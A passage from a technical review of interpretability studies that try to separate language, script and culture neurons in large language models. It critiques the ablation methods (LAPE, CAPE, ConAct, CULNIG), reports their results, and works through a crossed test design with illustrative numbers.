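where $M$ is the average similarity. A value above zero means that the word contributes more than the meaning. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the model partly replaces the word with its meaning as it goes along. Sparse autoencoders don't remove the effect. Between 18% and 36% of the features active on these words responded about equally to both senses.

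Ait Hou and Hwa didn't study other languages, but their result applies to any comparison in which one pair of texts shares more words than another. French and Spanish share many spellings, which may account for some of the neurons they have in common. The result also applies to the romanization study, where neuron overlap is low after romanizing Hindi, which replaces nearly every token, and high after shuffling it, which keeps nearly every token. Neurons that respond to particular written words would produce both results even if they didn't respond to script.

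The study therefore gives good evidence that LAPE's choice of neurons depends on the written form of the text. It doesn't show that script matters more than vocabulary, despite the paper's title. Some of the neurons may still track the language itself, since LAPE still chose some of them after the text was romanized. Those neurons also best predicted properties such as a language's family and grammar, though with so few languages some neurons would do well by chance.

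### Changing the script and keeping the language

Other experiments show that a model can control script separately from language. In *The Latin Substrate* (2026), Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B matching Hindi prompts in Devanagari and in Latin letters. While the model answered a romanized prompt, they replaced the outputs of five attention heads with those the same heads produced on the Devanagari version. When they did this at every token, the model switched to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Replacing the outputs of five random heads never caused the switch. Switching from Devanagari to Latin letters worked 77% of the time. Heads found using Hindi or Arabic also changed the script for most of the five other languages tested, including Russian, and the output generally stayed coherent.

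A neuron that seems necessary for Hindi might therefore only supply a signal to such heads. Gurgurov and colleagues leave open whether language neurons do this. An experimenter could test it by checking whether a model that stops writing Devanagari after ablation continues in romanized Hindi.

Some evidence also suggests that language features respond to more than the letters in the current token. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, put French and Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences. In Gemma 2 2B, the Spanish feature was more active on these nouns than on the same nouns alone, though the increase was smaller for Korean than for French. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) tracked a Chinese feature in models that sometimes switch to Chinese by mistake, and found that its value rose in the tokens before the first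 Chinese one. Removing the feature from the token just before the switch made these mistakes less common.

Both results are evidence against the simplest explanation, that each feature only detects the current token. But script or vocabulary could still explain them. Attention carries information forward from earlier words, so the Spanish feature may reflect the Spanish spelling of those words. The Chinese feature may activate because the model is about to output Chinese characters.

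*RomanLens* (2025) found that models often form a romanized version of a word in their late layers before writing it in its native script, though not for Chinese. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of transliteration, cites experiments in which models encoded concepts identically in native and romanized text. If so, models represent a Hindi sentence's content in largely the same way in either script, and the neurons that change with the script are mostly involved in reading and writing that script.

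### Text pairs for a further test

Nobody in these studies ablated language neurons selected in one natural script and measured the damage in another. Serbian would suit this well. The experimenter could select neurons on Cyrillic Serbian, with Russian and Bulgarian among the comparison languages so that neurons for Cyrillic letters don't look specific to Serbian. After mean-patching them, there are three outcomes to look for:

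- Damage to Serbian in both scripts, with little to Russian, would point to Serbian itself.
- Damage to Cyrillic Serbian and Russian, with little to Latin Serbian, would point to the Cyrillic script.
- Damage to Cyrillic Serbian alone would point to Serbian words as Cyrillic spells them.

Other pairs have different weaknesses, so agreement between them would be more convincing than any one result. Hindi and Urdu share most of their grammar and everyday words but not their script, though their formal vocabularies differ. Persian and Arabic share most of their letters and belong to unrelated families, but Persian has many Arabic loanwords. The experimenter could leave the loanwords out of the test sentences, or compare the damage on sentences with many loanwords and sentences with few. Random strings of Devanagari letters would show whether a neuron activates without real words. Even an intact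 model predicts random strings poorly, so they are more useful for recording activations than for measuring damage.

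## Separating culture from language and country names

A text about Iranian customs is usually in Persian and usually mentions Iran. A neuron that fires more on such texts than on texts about other cultures may therefore respond to the language, to the country's name, or to something about the culture itself.

Researchers have tried several ways to separate culture from language and country names. Namazifard and Galke select culture neurons with a method called CAPE, then remove those that LAPE selects for the language. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, keep the language constant by asking every question in English, and select neurons with a score called ConAct. Yamamoto and colleagues also use English questions to select neurons, and their method, CULNIG, adds controls for question format and country names.

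| | CAPE | ConAct | CULNIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | Entropy of firing rates | Gap between the two highest firing rates | Gradient times activation, minus controls |
| Material | Cultural texts | English questions about pictures | English multiple-choice questions |
| Cultures | 6 | 25 | 16, of which 8 tested singly |
| Intervention | Zeroing | Zeroing | Zeroing |
| Measure of damage | Perplexity | Accuracy and changed answers | Accuracy |
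| Random control | Same number of neurons | One set for all cultures | Same number, ten draws |

### Cultural texts in six languages

CAPE (Culture Activation Probability Entropy) applies LAPE to cultures instead of languages, with the same 1% cutoff. Namazifard and Galke took the text from MUREL, a corpus they assembled from 69 existing datasets. It has 85.2 million tokens, ranging from 10.8 million for Persian culture to 19.9 million for German. The text includes proverbs, idioms, poems, social norms, dialects, politeness and answers to values surveys. They used 10 million tokens per culture to select neurons and a separate 100,000 to measure the damage from ablation.

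The share of each culture's text that is in its own language is probably high, though the paper doesn't report it. The datasets it cites include Danish idioms, Persian irony, German fairy tales and classical Chinese poetry. The researchers also turned survey questions into statements, and the example they give is the German "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" (family is important in my life). If most of the texts are in the culture's own language, comparing Danish and Persian culture also compares the two languages. CAPE would then find many neurons even in a model with no information about either culture.

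To deal with this, they ran LAPE on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language and removed the resulting language neurons from the culture neurons. With $C_m$ for the neurons of culture $m$ and $L_k$ for those of its language $k$, the "pure" culture neurons are

$$P_m = C_m \setminus L_k$$

On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure in this sense. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating only the pure neurons raised perplexity about 76.3% as much as ablating all the culture neurons. It did little damage to performance on the other cultures, and ablating random neurons had almost no effect. Namazifard and Galke conclude that models encode much of their cultural knowledge separately from language.

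### What subtraction leaves behind

The subtraction removes only the neurons that LAPE ranks in its lowest 1%. For example, a Danish neuron ranked at 1.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on MUREL stays in the culture set and counts as pure, although it responds to Danish in both. Many neurons will fall near this cutoff, and small differences between the two text samples are enough to move them across it.

The two samples also differ in style. Danish encyclopedia articles seldom use the words for "I" and "you", so LAPE may drop a neuron that responds to them because it fires too rarely. The dialogues and survey statements in MUREL use these words often, so CAPE would select the neuron. The subtraction would leave it in, and it would be counted as a "pure Danish culture neuron" even though it responds to Danish pronouns.

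The formula also misses some language neurons because it subtracts only those for the culture's own language. If LAPE assigns a neuron to German alone and CAPE assigns it to Danish culture, the neuron stays in the pure Danish set.

Most importantly, the test text is still in Danish. Ablating any leftover neuron that helps the model with Danish will do damage on that text and not on the Persian text, as would ablating a neuron for Danish culture. The 76.3% therefore shows that the remaining neurons matter for those texts, but not why. It is also hard to compare with the 56.7%, because that figure is an average over four models and because the damage from ablating two parts of a set separately need not add up to the damage from ablating the whole set.

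A control would show how much of the pure set comes from the change of text. The experimenter could run LAPE on two ordinary corpora in the same six languages, such as Wikipedia and news, and subtract one set of neurons from the other. If about half of the neurons remained after that subtraction too, a pure share of 56.7% would be weak evidence for culture neurons.

Namazifard and Galke also report that no neuron was in the pure set of all six cultures, and take this to mean that cultural representations are highly specific. But their selector excludes neurons that fire equally often for all six cultures, so almost no other result was possible.

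A smaller problem is the paper's count of 100,352 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models. That count is 28 layers times 3,584, the length of the model's token vector, but figures in Zhao and colleagues imply about 530,000 neurons for a model built on the same network. The 1,004 neurons selected in Qwen would then be about 0.2% of the total, not 1%.

### English questions about pictures

Zhao and colleagues avoid most of this by never changing the language. They tested three models that take both pictures and text, using CVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs from many countries, such as one of tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame and jaggery. The questions come from local contributors and exist in both the contributors' languages and English, but the researchers used only the English versions. They grouped the questions into 25 cultures. Most were a single pair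 of country and language, but India, Indonesia and the Spanish-speaking countries were each pooled into one culture. They used half of the questions to select neurons and the other half for testing.

For each neuron $j$, they measured how often it fired on questions from each culture, counting only questions the model had answered correctly. ConAct (Contrastive Activation Margin) is the gap between the highest firing rate and the second highest:

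$$\text{ConAct}_j = r_j^{(1)} - r_j^{(2)}$$

ConAct can assign a neuron only to the culture for which it fires most often. Suppose a neuron fires on 40% of tokens for Brazil, 38% for Ireland and 5% for each of the other 23 cultures. Its average is about 8%, so a selector based on distance from the average would choose it for both Brazil and Ireland. ConAct gives it a score of only 0.02, the gap between Brazil and Ireland, and will probably not select it. The method therefore favours neurons that fire mainly for one culture, but misses those that related cultures share.

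Each of the 25 culture sets contains 1% of the model's feed-forward neurons. Because no neuron can belong to two sets, together they make up a quarter of those neurons. It is unlikely that so many are specialised for culture, and many were probably selected for small differences in firing rate.

The researchers zeroed each set and tested the model on every culture. They recorded the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the flip rate, which is the percentage of answers that changed at all:

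| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pangea-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, own culture | −5.52 | −4.33 | −1.39 |
| Accuracy, other cultures | −0.64 | −0.72 | −0.63 |
| Accuracy, random neurons | −0.19 | +1.02 | −0.50 |
| Flip rate, own culture | 12.61 | 12.99 | 9.58 |
| Flip rate, other cultures | 4.25 | 7.34 | 7.63 |
| Flip rate, random neurons | 4.66 | 6.45 | 7.01 |

The random control is weak. It is a single set of neurons, drawn from the whole model and shared by all the cultures, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between draws. The sets selected for other cultures are a better control. When the test questions are about Brazil, for example, the same selector chose the sets for the other 24 cultures, and each has as many neurons as Brazil's set. In Qwen and Pangea, the other cultures' sets did much less harm than the tested culture's own set.

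Most cultures have only 100 to 200 test questions. With 150 questions, a fall of 5.5 points is about eight answers. If 12.6% of the answers change and each change is as likely to help as to hurt, chance will often move one culture's score by about 3 points. Averaged over 25 cultures, this variation falls to about 0.6 points, so the averages for Qwen and Pangea are convincing, but most results for single cultures aren't. In LLaVA, the gap between a culture's own set and the others is 0.76 points, which is too small to rely on.

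Some of the neurons were selected using even less data. Pangea answered only about 22 of the 101 Japanese selection questions correctly, slightly fewer than expected from guessing among four options, and the researchers used those 22 to choose several thousand "Japanese" neurons.

They also split two of the pooled groups for Qwen, and the method separated the neighbouring cultures within them less well than it separated distant ones. Among the six Indian languages, ablating a language's own neurons changed accuracy on its questions by between −3.0 and +4.0 points, with the 4.0-point rise for Marathi. Among seven Spanish-speaking countries, the largest fall in accuracy was 6.8 points, for Mexico. Ablating Chile's neurons changed 12.0% of the answers about Chile, but ablating one country's neurons often changed 7.5% to 12% of the answers about another.

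Even where the effect is solid, it may reflect visual cues in the photographs rather than culture. The model reads a photograph as a series of tokens, usually many more than the question has, and the firing rates count all of them. A neuron that responds to snow would look like a Norwegian or Mongolian culture neuron, and one that responds to Devanagari on shop signs would look like an Indian one. Zhao and colleagues mention landscapes and local imagery as possible cues, and describe what they measure as closer to visual cultural knowledge than to culture as people practise it through language.

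The first version of the paper called the ablations causal tests. The latest version's abstract calls them diagnostic, although its methods section still refers to causally testing the neurons. "Diagnostic" is the safer word, because a loss of accuracy doesn't show that the neurons represent a culture.

### Removing the task and the country's name

CULNIG scores neurons by gradient times activation on BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in 16 cultures. A typical question is which snack is common for preschool children in the UK, with a cookie, an egg, fruit and jelly as the options. A neuron could score highly on this question because it helps the model choose a letter and put it in the required format, or because it responds to the name "UK", even if it encodes nothing about British snacks.

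To filter out neurons that handle only the format, Yamamoto and colleagues deleted the question and kept the answer options and instructions. They subtracted each neuron's score on this version from its score on the full one. A format neuron should score about the same on both, so the subtraction leaves little of its score.

For country names, they had ChatGPT write 50 short reading exercises with a blank for the country. In one, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, hears back from one and works there over the summer, and the model has to say where he went. This requires reading and remembering the country's name, but no knowledge of the country. They used half of the exercises to select neurons, and removed the 1% that scored highest.

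The remaining neurons are the "culture-general" set. They come from the top 1% of feed-forward neurons and the top 0.2% of entries in the query, key and value vectors of attention, which the researchers also count as neurons. In gemma-3-12b-it, the set contains 8,087 neurons, or 0.7% of the total.

To find neurons specific to a country $c$, they computed the scores on that country's questions alone, took the top 0.3%, removed the country-name neurons again, and then compared each neuron's score $s_c$ with its scores on all 16 cultures:

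$$z_c = \frac{s_c - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the cultures. They dropped neurons with $z_c$ below 0.5. This threshold is mild, since the same neuron can exceed it for up to 12 of the 16 cultures. In gemma-3-12b-it, the top 0.3% is about 3,390 neurons, and the number that passed both filters ranged from 2,101 for South Korea to 3,041 for the United States.

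### Do the controls work?

Yamamoto and colleagues tested their controls by leaving them out. Without the question-removed version, the method selected fewer neurons in gemma-3-12b-it, and ablating them did almost the same damage on BLEnD. But accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of general common sense, fell to 70.1%, compared with 75.1% when the control was used. The control therefore excludes neurons that the model needs for other tasks.

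The country-name filter made almost no difference in four of the six models, but it had a large effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and phi-4. Without the filter, ablating the selected neurons lowered accuracy on the reading exercises from 100% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to 0.13% in phi-4. With the filter, accuracy after ablation was 96% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 100% in phi-4.

A score of 0% is worse than guessing. The exercises have four options, so a model that had only lost track of the country would still be right about a quarter of the time. These models had probably stopped giving usable answers or begun choosing wrong ones systematically. Some of the neurons that the filter removed may therefore do something more general than recognise country names.

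The filter also covers only country names. A neuron that responds to "Tehran" or "kimchi" would pass, because the exercises require neither word. Since the intact models score 100%, the exercises are too easy to reveal a partial loss.

### Damage on cultural and general questions

After ablating the culture-general neurons, Yamamoto and colleagues tested the models on BLEnD questions from the subjects they had kept out of the selection. These are the accuracies, in percent, with random sets averaged over ten draws:

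| Model | BLEnD, intact | BLEnD, culture neurons off | BLEnD, random off | CommonsenseQA, intact | CommonsenseQA, culture neurons off | CommonsenseQA, random off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 61.4 | 40.0 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 79.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.0 | 35.8 | 65.5 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |
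| phi-4 | 63.9 | 35.1 | 63.3 | 80.4 | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 58.0 | 35.5 | 57.6 | 79.7 | 71.9 | 78.9 |

Guessing scores 25% on BLEnD and 20% on CommonsenseQA. The margin over guessing for gemma-3-12b-it fell by 67% on BLEnD and 8% on CommonsenseQA. This is good evidence that the neurons matter more for the cultural questions than for the general ones. All the questions are in English, so a difference between languages can't explain the gap.

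Llama is the exception, losing 80% of its margin on BLEnD but also 44% on CommonsenseQA. Its score on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, fell from 64.4% to 48.6%, which is about the level of guessing. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that some CommonsenseQA questions are cultural, such as one about the island country where ferrets are popular. Such questions may explain the small drops in other models, but they hardly explain Llama's. The Llama neurons seem to be for answering questions in general.

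The random sets did little harm on average, but in gemma-3-27b-it their results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points on CulturalBench and 9.9 on QNLI. One of the ten sets may have included a unit that the model needs for all tasks.

The effect of ablation also depended on the test. In gemma-3-12b-it, ablation removed 67% of the margin on BLEnD but only 30% on CulturalBench, a different set of multiple-choice questions about culture. On BLEnD's short-answer questions, which the model had to answer in each culture's language without any options, the score fell by 16%, from 51.1% to 42.8%. The tests differ in difficulty, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the loss was greatest where the questions had the same format as those used for selection. This suggests that the question-removed control didn't catch every neuron involved in the format. The drop on short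 answers shows that the effect isn't confined to multiple choice or to English.

On WorldValuesBench, where the model predicts how people in a country answered a survey about their values, ablation lowered the score in four models and slightly raised it in phi-4 and Falcon3.

In a related experiment, the researchers trained gemma-3-12b-it on two ordinary language tasks while updating only about 10% of its parameters. Cultural scores fell when they updated the parts with the most culture-general neurons, and hardly changed when they updated parts with none. But the parts with the most culture-general neurons were all feed-forward layers from the early and middle part of the network, while the parts with none were mostly attention and very late layers. Training those feed-forward layers might have damaged factual knowledge of any kind, and the experiment didn't test non-cultural facts.

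### Countries and their neighbours

For the country-specific neurons, Yamamoto and colleagues ranked the 16 cultures in BLEnD by how much accuracy each one lost. A rank of 1 means the largest loss, and an unrelated culture would average 8.5. These are some of the ranks, averaged over the six models:

| Questions about | Mexican neurons off | Chinese neurons off | South Korean neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
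| Mexico | 1.2 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| China | 10.0 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| South Korea | 9.5 | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| Spain | 3.8 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| North Korea | 11.7 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

For all eight countries tested, each country's neurons affected questions about that country most, though less clearly for Iran, which had an average rank of 3.5. Mexico and China show the pattern of a double dissociation, at least in ranks. Because both sets of questions are in English, this is much better evidence of a country-specific effect than a rise in perplexity on Chinese text would be.

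The researchers also conclude that related cultures share neurons. Their main example is that the Mexican neurons affected Spain second most, but the Chinese neurons affected Spain just as much. The questions about Spain seem easy to disrupt, as Vietnamese was in some of the language studies. North Korea is a better example, because it ranked between 11 and 13 for six of the eight sets of neurons but 6.5 for the South Korean set.

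Not every set of neurons was specific to one culture. Ablating the Indonesian neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered BLEnD accuracy for all the cultures, and the researchers suggest that these neurons may be important for understanding the task.

### The attempt to reproduce CAPE

CULNIG's neurons are mostly in the early and middle feed-forward layers, while Namazifard and Galke found culture neurons mainly in the upper ones. To look into the difference, Yamamoto and colleagues ran LAPE and CAPE on gemma-3-12b-it with the original code. They obtained these numbers of neurons:

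| | Danish | German | English | Persian | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language neurons (LAPE) | 914 | 1,087 | 773 | 1,115 | 1,157 | 2,440 |
| Culture neurons (CAPE) | 412 | 477 | 1,059 | 718 | 810 | 3,897 |
| Culture neurons after subtraction | 60 | 80 | 644 | 264 | 221 | 2,462 |

Pooled across cultures, 51% of the culture neurons remained after the subtraction, close to the original average of 56.7%. But two thirds of those remaining were Chinese culture neurons. Only 15% of the Danish culture neurons and 17% of the German ones remained, so most of the neurons CAPE had identified for those two cultures were language neurons.

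Part of the original result held up: ablating the language neurons or the full culture sets raised perplexity most on the matching part of MUREL. But ablating the pure neurons had little effect on perplexity, whereas Namazifard and Galke had found that these neurons accounted for most of the increase. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of CAPE's culture neurons are really language neurons.

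The researchers selected the LAPE neurons using Wikipedia text that was not chosen for its cultural content, but ablating them damaged the matching "culture" most. A neuron can therefore pass the MUREL test by being important for the language.

They then tried all three kinds of neurons on BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd, a test of etiquette. No kind changed the scores much.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflict:

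- The model. The original study used the base version of Gemma 3, and the replication used the version trained to follow instructions. Settings such as the length of the input may also have differed.
- The language of the test. The benchmark questions were in English, and all three kinds of neurons had their smallest effect on English text. If CAPE's neurons belong to Danish or Persian, they should make little difference to a question in English about Denmark or Iran.
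- The measure. Perplexity depends on every token in a text, while accuracy depends on the answer to one question.
- The selector. CAPE looks for neurons that fire often over a whole text, while CULNIG takes each neuron's highest score at any single token.

The measures can differ greatly. Suppose only two tokens in a 100-token passage about the Persian new year require knowledge of the festival. If an ablation raises the NLL of those two by 3 nats each, the average NLL rises by 0.06 nats and perplexity by 6%. If another ablation raises the NLL of all 100 tokens by 0.3 nats, perplexity rises by 35%. The first would probably ruin the model's answer to a question about the festival, and the second might not change it. Perplexity is therefore better at detecting neurons for a language than neurons for a few facts about a culture.

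A check by Yamamoto and colleagues suggests that the way of combining tokens explains some of the difference in layers. When they repeated CULNIG with each neuron's average score over the tokens instead of its highest, it selected neurons in the very early and very late layers, roughly where the CAPE neurons in the replication were. Ablating these neurons lowered BLEnD accuracy only to 59.5%. Both versions scored neurons with gradients, so the choice between gradients and firing rates can't explain the change of layers.

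Zhao and colleagues, whose vision-language study is separate from this dispute, also tried an entropy selector similar to CAPE's on their English questions. In all three models, ablating a culture's own neurons hurt performance on that culture's questions about as much as ablating another culture's neurons did. Ablating the culture's own neurons did 0.05 points more damage in Qwen, 0.38 points more in Pangea, and 0.01 points less in LLaVA. Their procedure differed from CAPE's in that they chose the most active neurons from a larger group with low entropy. But in both studies, entropy selection stopped producing culture-specific damage once the questions were all in English.

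Ablating the CAPE neurons and asking BLEnD's short-answer questions in each culture's own language would help resolve the discrepancy, as would ablating the CULNIG neurons and measuring perplexity on MUREL. Yamamoto and colleagues report neither test and leave the question to future work.

The CAPE paper does not respond to the replication, but its wording became slightly more cautious. The preprint's abstract says that culture neurons can be modulated "independently" of language neurons, while the abstract that Namazifard and Galke published in December 2025 says "largely independently". Nothing indicates that the replication prompted the change.

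### Neurons with several functions

Even a well-controlled set may contain few neurons that deal with a culture as such. Yamamoto and colleagues compared single neurons' scores across questions. Their highest-scoring culture-general neuron in gemma-3-12b-it helped on only 29% of the questions they examined, which spanned different subjects and countries. The top neuron for Iran helped on 38% of the questions about Iran, but it also scored highly on some questions about Azerbaijan.

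The researchers think that these neurons encode particular pieces of knowledge, because a neuron that represented which culture a question was about should help on most questions about that culture. But the scores would also fit a neuron that responds to a few words, such as "rice" or "wedding", which appear in only some questions. Rewording the questions while keeping their meaning would help distinguish these explanations, because a neuron that depends on certain words should lose its effect when those words are gone.

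The neurons also depended on the benchmark. When the researchers selected them with NormAd instead of BLEnD, they got 7,989 neurons, of which only 1,347 were among the 8,087 from BLEnD. These are the results of ablating different parts of the two sets:

| Neurons ablated | Number | BLEnD | NormAd |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.2 | 55.4 |
| Selected with both | 1,347 | 55.2 | 54.1 |
| Selected with BLEnD only | 6,740 | 51.4 | 51.1 |
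| Selected with NormAd only | 6,642 | 62.2 | 50.5 |

Ablating the shared neurons lowered the BLEnD score the most per neuron, about 3.5 times as much as ablating those selected only with BLEnD. Ablating the BLEnD-only neurons also lowered the NormAd score almost as much as ablating the NormAd-only neurons did. Yamamoto and colleagues infer that the same neurons can hold both cultural knowledge and values. The result could also arise because both tests draw on the same general knowledge of everyday life, since the NormAd stories are about ordinary situations too.

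Because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, some researchers study learned features instead. In *Language over Content*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied such features in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 using a transcoder, a network that imitates a feed-forward layer with many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For 50 BLEnD questions, they traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They then compared these paths between versions of the questions, scoring overlap from 0 (no connections in common) to 1 (the same connections with the same strengths).

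The overlap ranged from 0.04 to 0.60 when the country changed and the language stayed the same, but it was never above 0.03 when the country stayed the same and the language changed between English, Spanish, Chinese and Korean. Using features therefore doesn't by itself remove the influence of language, and comparing Danish questions about Denmark with Persian questions about Iran would mostly measure the difference between the two languages.

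The comparison favours language, however, because translating a question replaces nearly all of its tokens, while changing the country may replace only one or two, and texts that share words tend to share features whatever they mean. The individual values are also erratic. The paths for questions about Spain and Mexico overlapped by 0.41 in South Korean wording but by only 0.05 in North Korean wording. Cho and colleagues didn't ablate or steer any of the features, so their results show which paths the model used for each question, but not which parts of those paths it needed for the cultural content.

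## A complete test worked through

Suppose an experimenter has found 2,000 neurons that fire much more often on Persian texts about Iran than on German texts about Germany. The experimenter wants to test whether these neurons respond to Iranian culture. They might respond to the Persian language instead, or to both, because the two sets of texts differ in both language and subject. The label "illustrative" marks the example's made-up numbers.

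### Four test sets

The experimenter takes questions about everyday life, such as what preschool children usually eat as a snack. Each question is a template with a blank for the country, so it gives four versions:

| | About Iran | About Germany |
|---|---|---|
| In Persian | d(Persian, Iran) | d(Persian, Germany) |
| In German | d(German, Iran) | d(German, Germany) |

Here d(language, culture) is the damage in one cell. It is the percentage-point fall in accuracy after ablating the 2,000 neurons, minus the fall after ablating matched random neurons.

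Every version of the prompt has to name its country. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that models draw on different cultural information when people ask the same question in different languages. If the country were missing, the model might describe an Iranian snack in Persian and a German one in German, so changing the language would also change the culture.

Three quantities summarise the four cells. The language effect is the average damage in Persian minus the average damage in German:

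$$L = \frac{d(\text{Persian, Iran}) + d(\text{Persian, Germany})}{2} - \frac{d(\text{German, Iran}) + d(\text{German, Germany})}{2}$$

The culture effect is the average damage on Iran minus the average damage on Germany:

$$C = \frac{d(\text{Persian, Iran}) + d(\text{German, Iran})}{2} - \frac{d(\text{Persian, Germany}) + d(\text{German, Germany})}{2}$$

The interaction is the extra damage on Iran when the questions are in Persian, compared with the extra damage on Iran when they are in German:

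$$I = \big[d(\text{Persian, Iran}) - d(\text{Persian, Germany})\big] - \big[d(\text{German, Iran}) - d(\text{German, Germany})\big]$$

### Three sets of neurons

These are illustrative results for a set that carries the language, a set that carries the culture, and a set that matters only for Persian questions about Iran:

| | Language set | Culture set | Match-only set |
|---|---|---|---|
| d(Persian, Iran) | 20 | 16 | 18 |
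| d(Persian, Germany) | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| d(German, Iran) | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| d(German, Germany) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Language effect | 17 | 1 | 8 |
| Culture effect | 1 | 13 | 8 |
| Interaction | 2 | 2 | 16 |

The match-only set has a language effect of 8 and a culture effect of 8 because both averages include the one badly damaged cell. Ablating the set does almost no damage on Persian questions about Germany or German questions about Iran. A set that carried both language and culture, with damage of 20, 10, 10 and 0, would have similar effects of 10 and 10, but its interaction would be zero. The experimenter should therefore look at the interaction and the four cells before interpreting the language and culture effects.

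Many studies test only the matched cells, Persian about Iran and German about Germany. The difference between those two cells always equals $L + C$. In the table it is 18 for the language set, 14 for the culture set and 16 for the match-only set, so the three sets look alike. Namazifard and Galke's perplexity matrix has this limitation to the extent that each culture's texts are in its own language. Tests in a single language can instead miss an effect. If the experimenter asked only in German, the match-only set would appear to do nothing.

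The choice of scale can also produce an interaction. Suppose the intact model answers 60% of questions about Iran correctly in Persian and 30% in German, and the ablation halves both scores without affecting questions about Germany. The damage is 30 points in Persian and 15 in German, an interaction of 15 points, although the model lost the same share of its correct answers in both languages. Reporting the damage both in points and as a share of the intact score would reveal this.

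### A crossed evaluation of intact models

Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, crossed language with culture to evaluate models without ablating them. They extended BLEnD to 9,500 short-answer questions in English and six other languages, including Persian. Each of the six languages was crossed only with English, so the Persian questions are about Iran and the United States. These are Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the Chinese part:

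| | About the US | About China |
|---|---|---|
| In English | 83 | 70 |
| In Chinese | 82 | 76 |

The interaction is (76 − 82) − (70 − 83), or 7 points. Ying and colleagues call this pattern Cultural-Linguistic Synergy. Averaged over eight models, scores on Chinese culture were 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and scores on Indonesian culture were 15.7 points higher in Indonesian. Scores on Iranian culture were about one point lower in Persian than in English, which Ying and colleagues attribute to models with little or no Persian training data. An experimenter therefore needs a model that handles Persian well, or there may be little for an ablation to damage.

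*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) similarly crosses four societies with four languages. Prompting in local languages had made models' estimates of social norms vary more between societies and modestly improved their accuracy, and the crossing was used to check whether the added variation reflected real cultural differences.

Ying and colleagues also looked at neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each question, they took the neurons with the five highest activations in each layer while the model answered. They then calculated what share of the neurons for the Persian version were missing from the English version's list:

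$$p = \frac{|N_{\text{Persian}} \setminus N_{\text{English}}|}{|N_{\text{Persian}}|}$$

In Llama, this share was higher for questions about Iran than for those about the United States, and the model also answered questions about Iran better in Persian than in English. In Qwen, neither was true. The two comparisons also matched in most of the other languages, but not in Spanish.

This is evidence that activations depend on the combination of language and culture, but it doesn't show that the extra neurons produce the better answers. Ying and colleagues masked neurons only to choose the cutoff of five. They looked for a cutoff where masking hurt answers to English questions about American culture much more than answers to science questions. They did not ablate the neurons found only in the Persian version and compare the damage across the four cells.

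The link between the share and the scores may also have a simpler cause. A model that does better in Persian must answer some questions correctly in Persian and wrongly in English. Those answers differ in content as well as language, and the difference in content alone could explain why different neurons are involved. As with CAPE's subtraction, tiny differences can also move a neuron across the cutoff, for example if it ranks fifth in Persian and sixth in English.

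### What translation adds and removes

The obvious way to build the four test sets is to have Iranians write the Persian questions about Iran, have Germans write the German questions about Germany, and translate both. But the interaction can also be written as

$$I = \big[d(\text{Persian, Iran}) + d(\text{German, Germany})\big] - \big[d(\text{Persian, Germany}) + d(\text{German, Iran})\big]$$

The first bracket now contains only original questions and the second only translations. A set of neurons that matters more for natural wording than for translated wording would produce an interaction even if it had nothing to do with culture.

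The scores from Ying and colleagues have the same problem, because their matched questions are originals and their mismatched ones are translations. Four researchers checked 100 of the questions GPT-4o had translated and gave 97.8% full marks for accuracy and format, but an accurate translation can still be worded in a way no native speaker would choose.

Translation removes idioms, forms of politeness and words with no equivalent. A German version may replace *haft-sin*, the name of the table Iranians set for the new year, with a description, so a neuron that responds to the word would have nothing to respond to. Translation also adds explanations and foreign names in unfamiliar spellings. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) found that the source language of models' texts was harder to identify once the texts were translated and their names masked, so wording and names account for part of what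 looks like cultural grounding.

One solution is to write every question in a third language, such as English, and translate it into both Persian and German, which makes all four cells translations. This removes Persian idioms from every cell, so the test covers facts about Iranian life more than ways of expressing them. The experimenter can run the original questions separately to see how much the wording matters.

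After an ablation, the model may answer a Persian question correctly but in English. A scorer that accepts only Persian answers would mark this wrong, and the error could be mistaken for lost knowledge. Recording the language of each answer separately from its correctness avoids this mistake.

### How many questions

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

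$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

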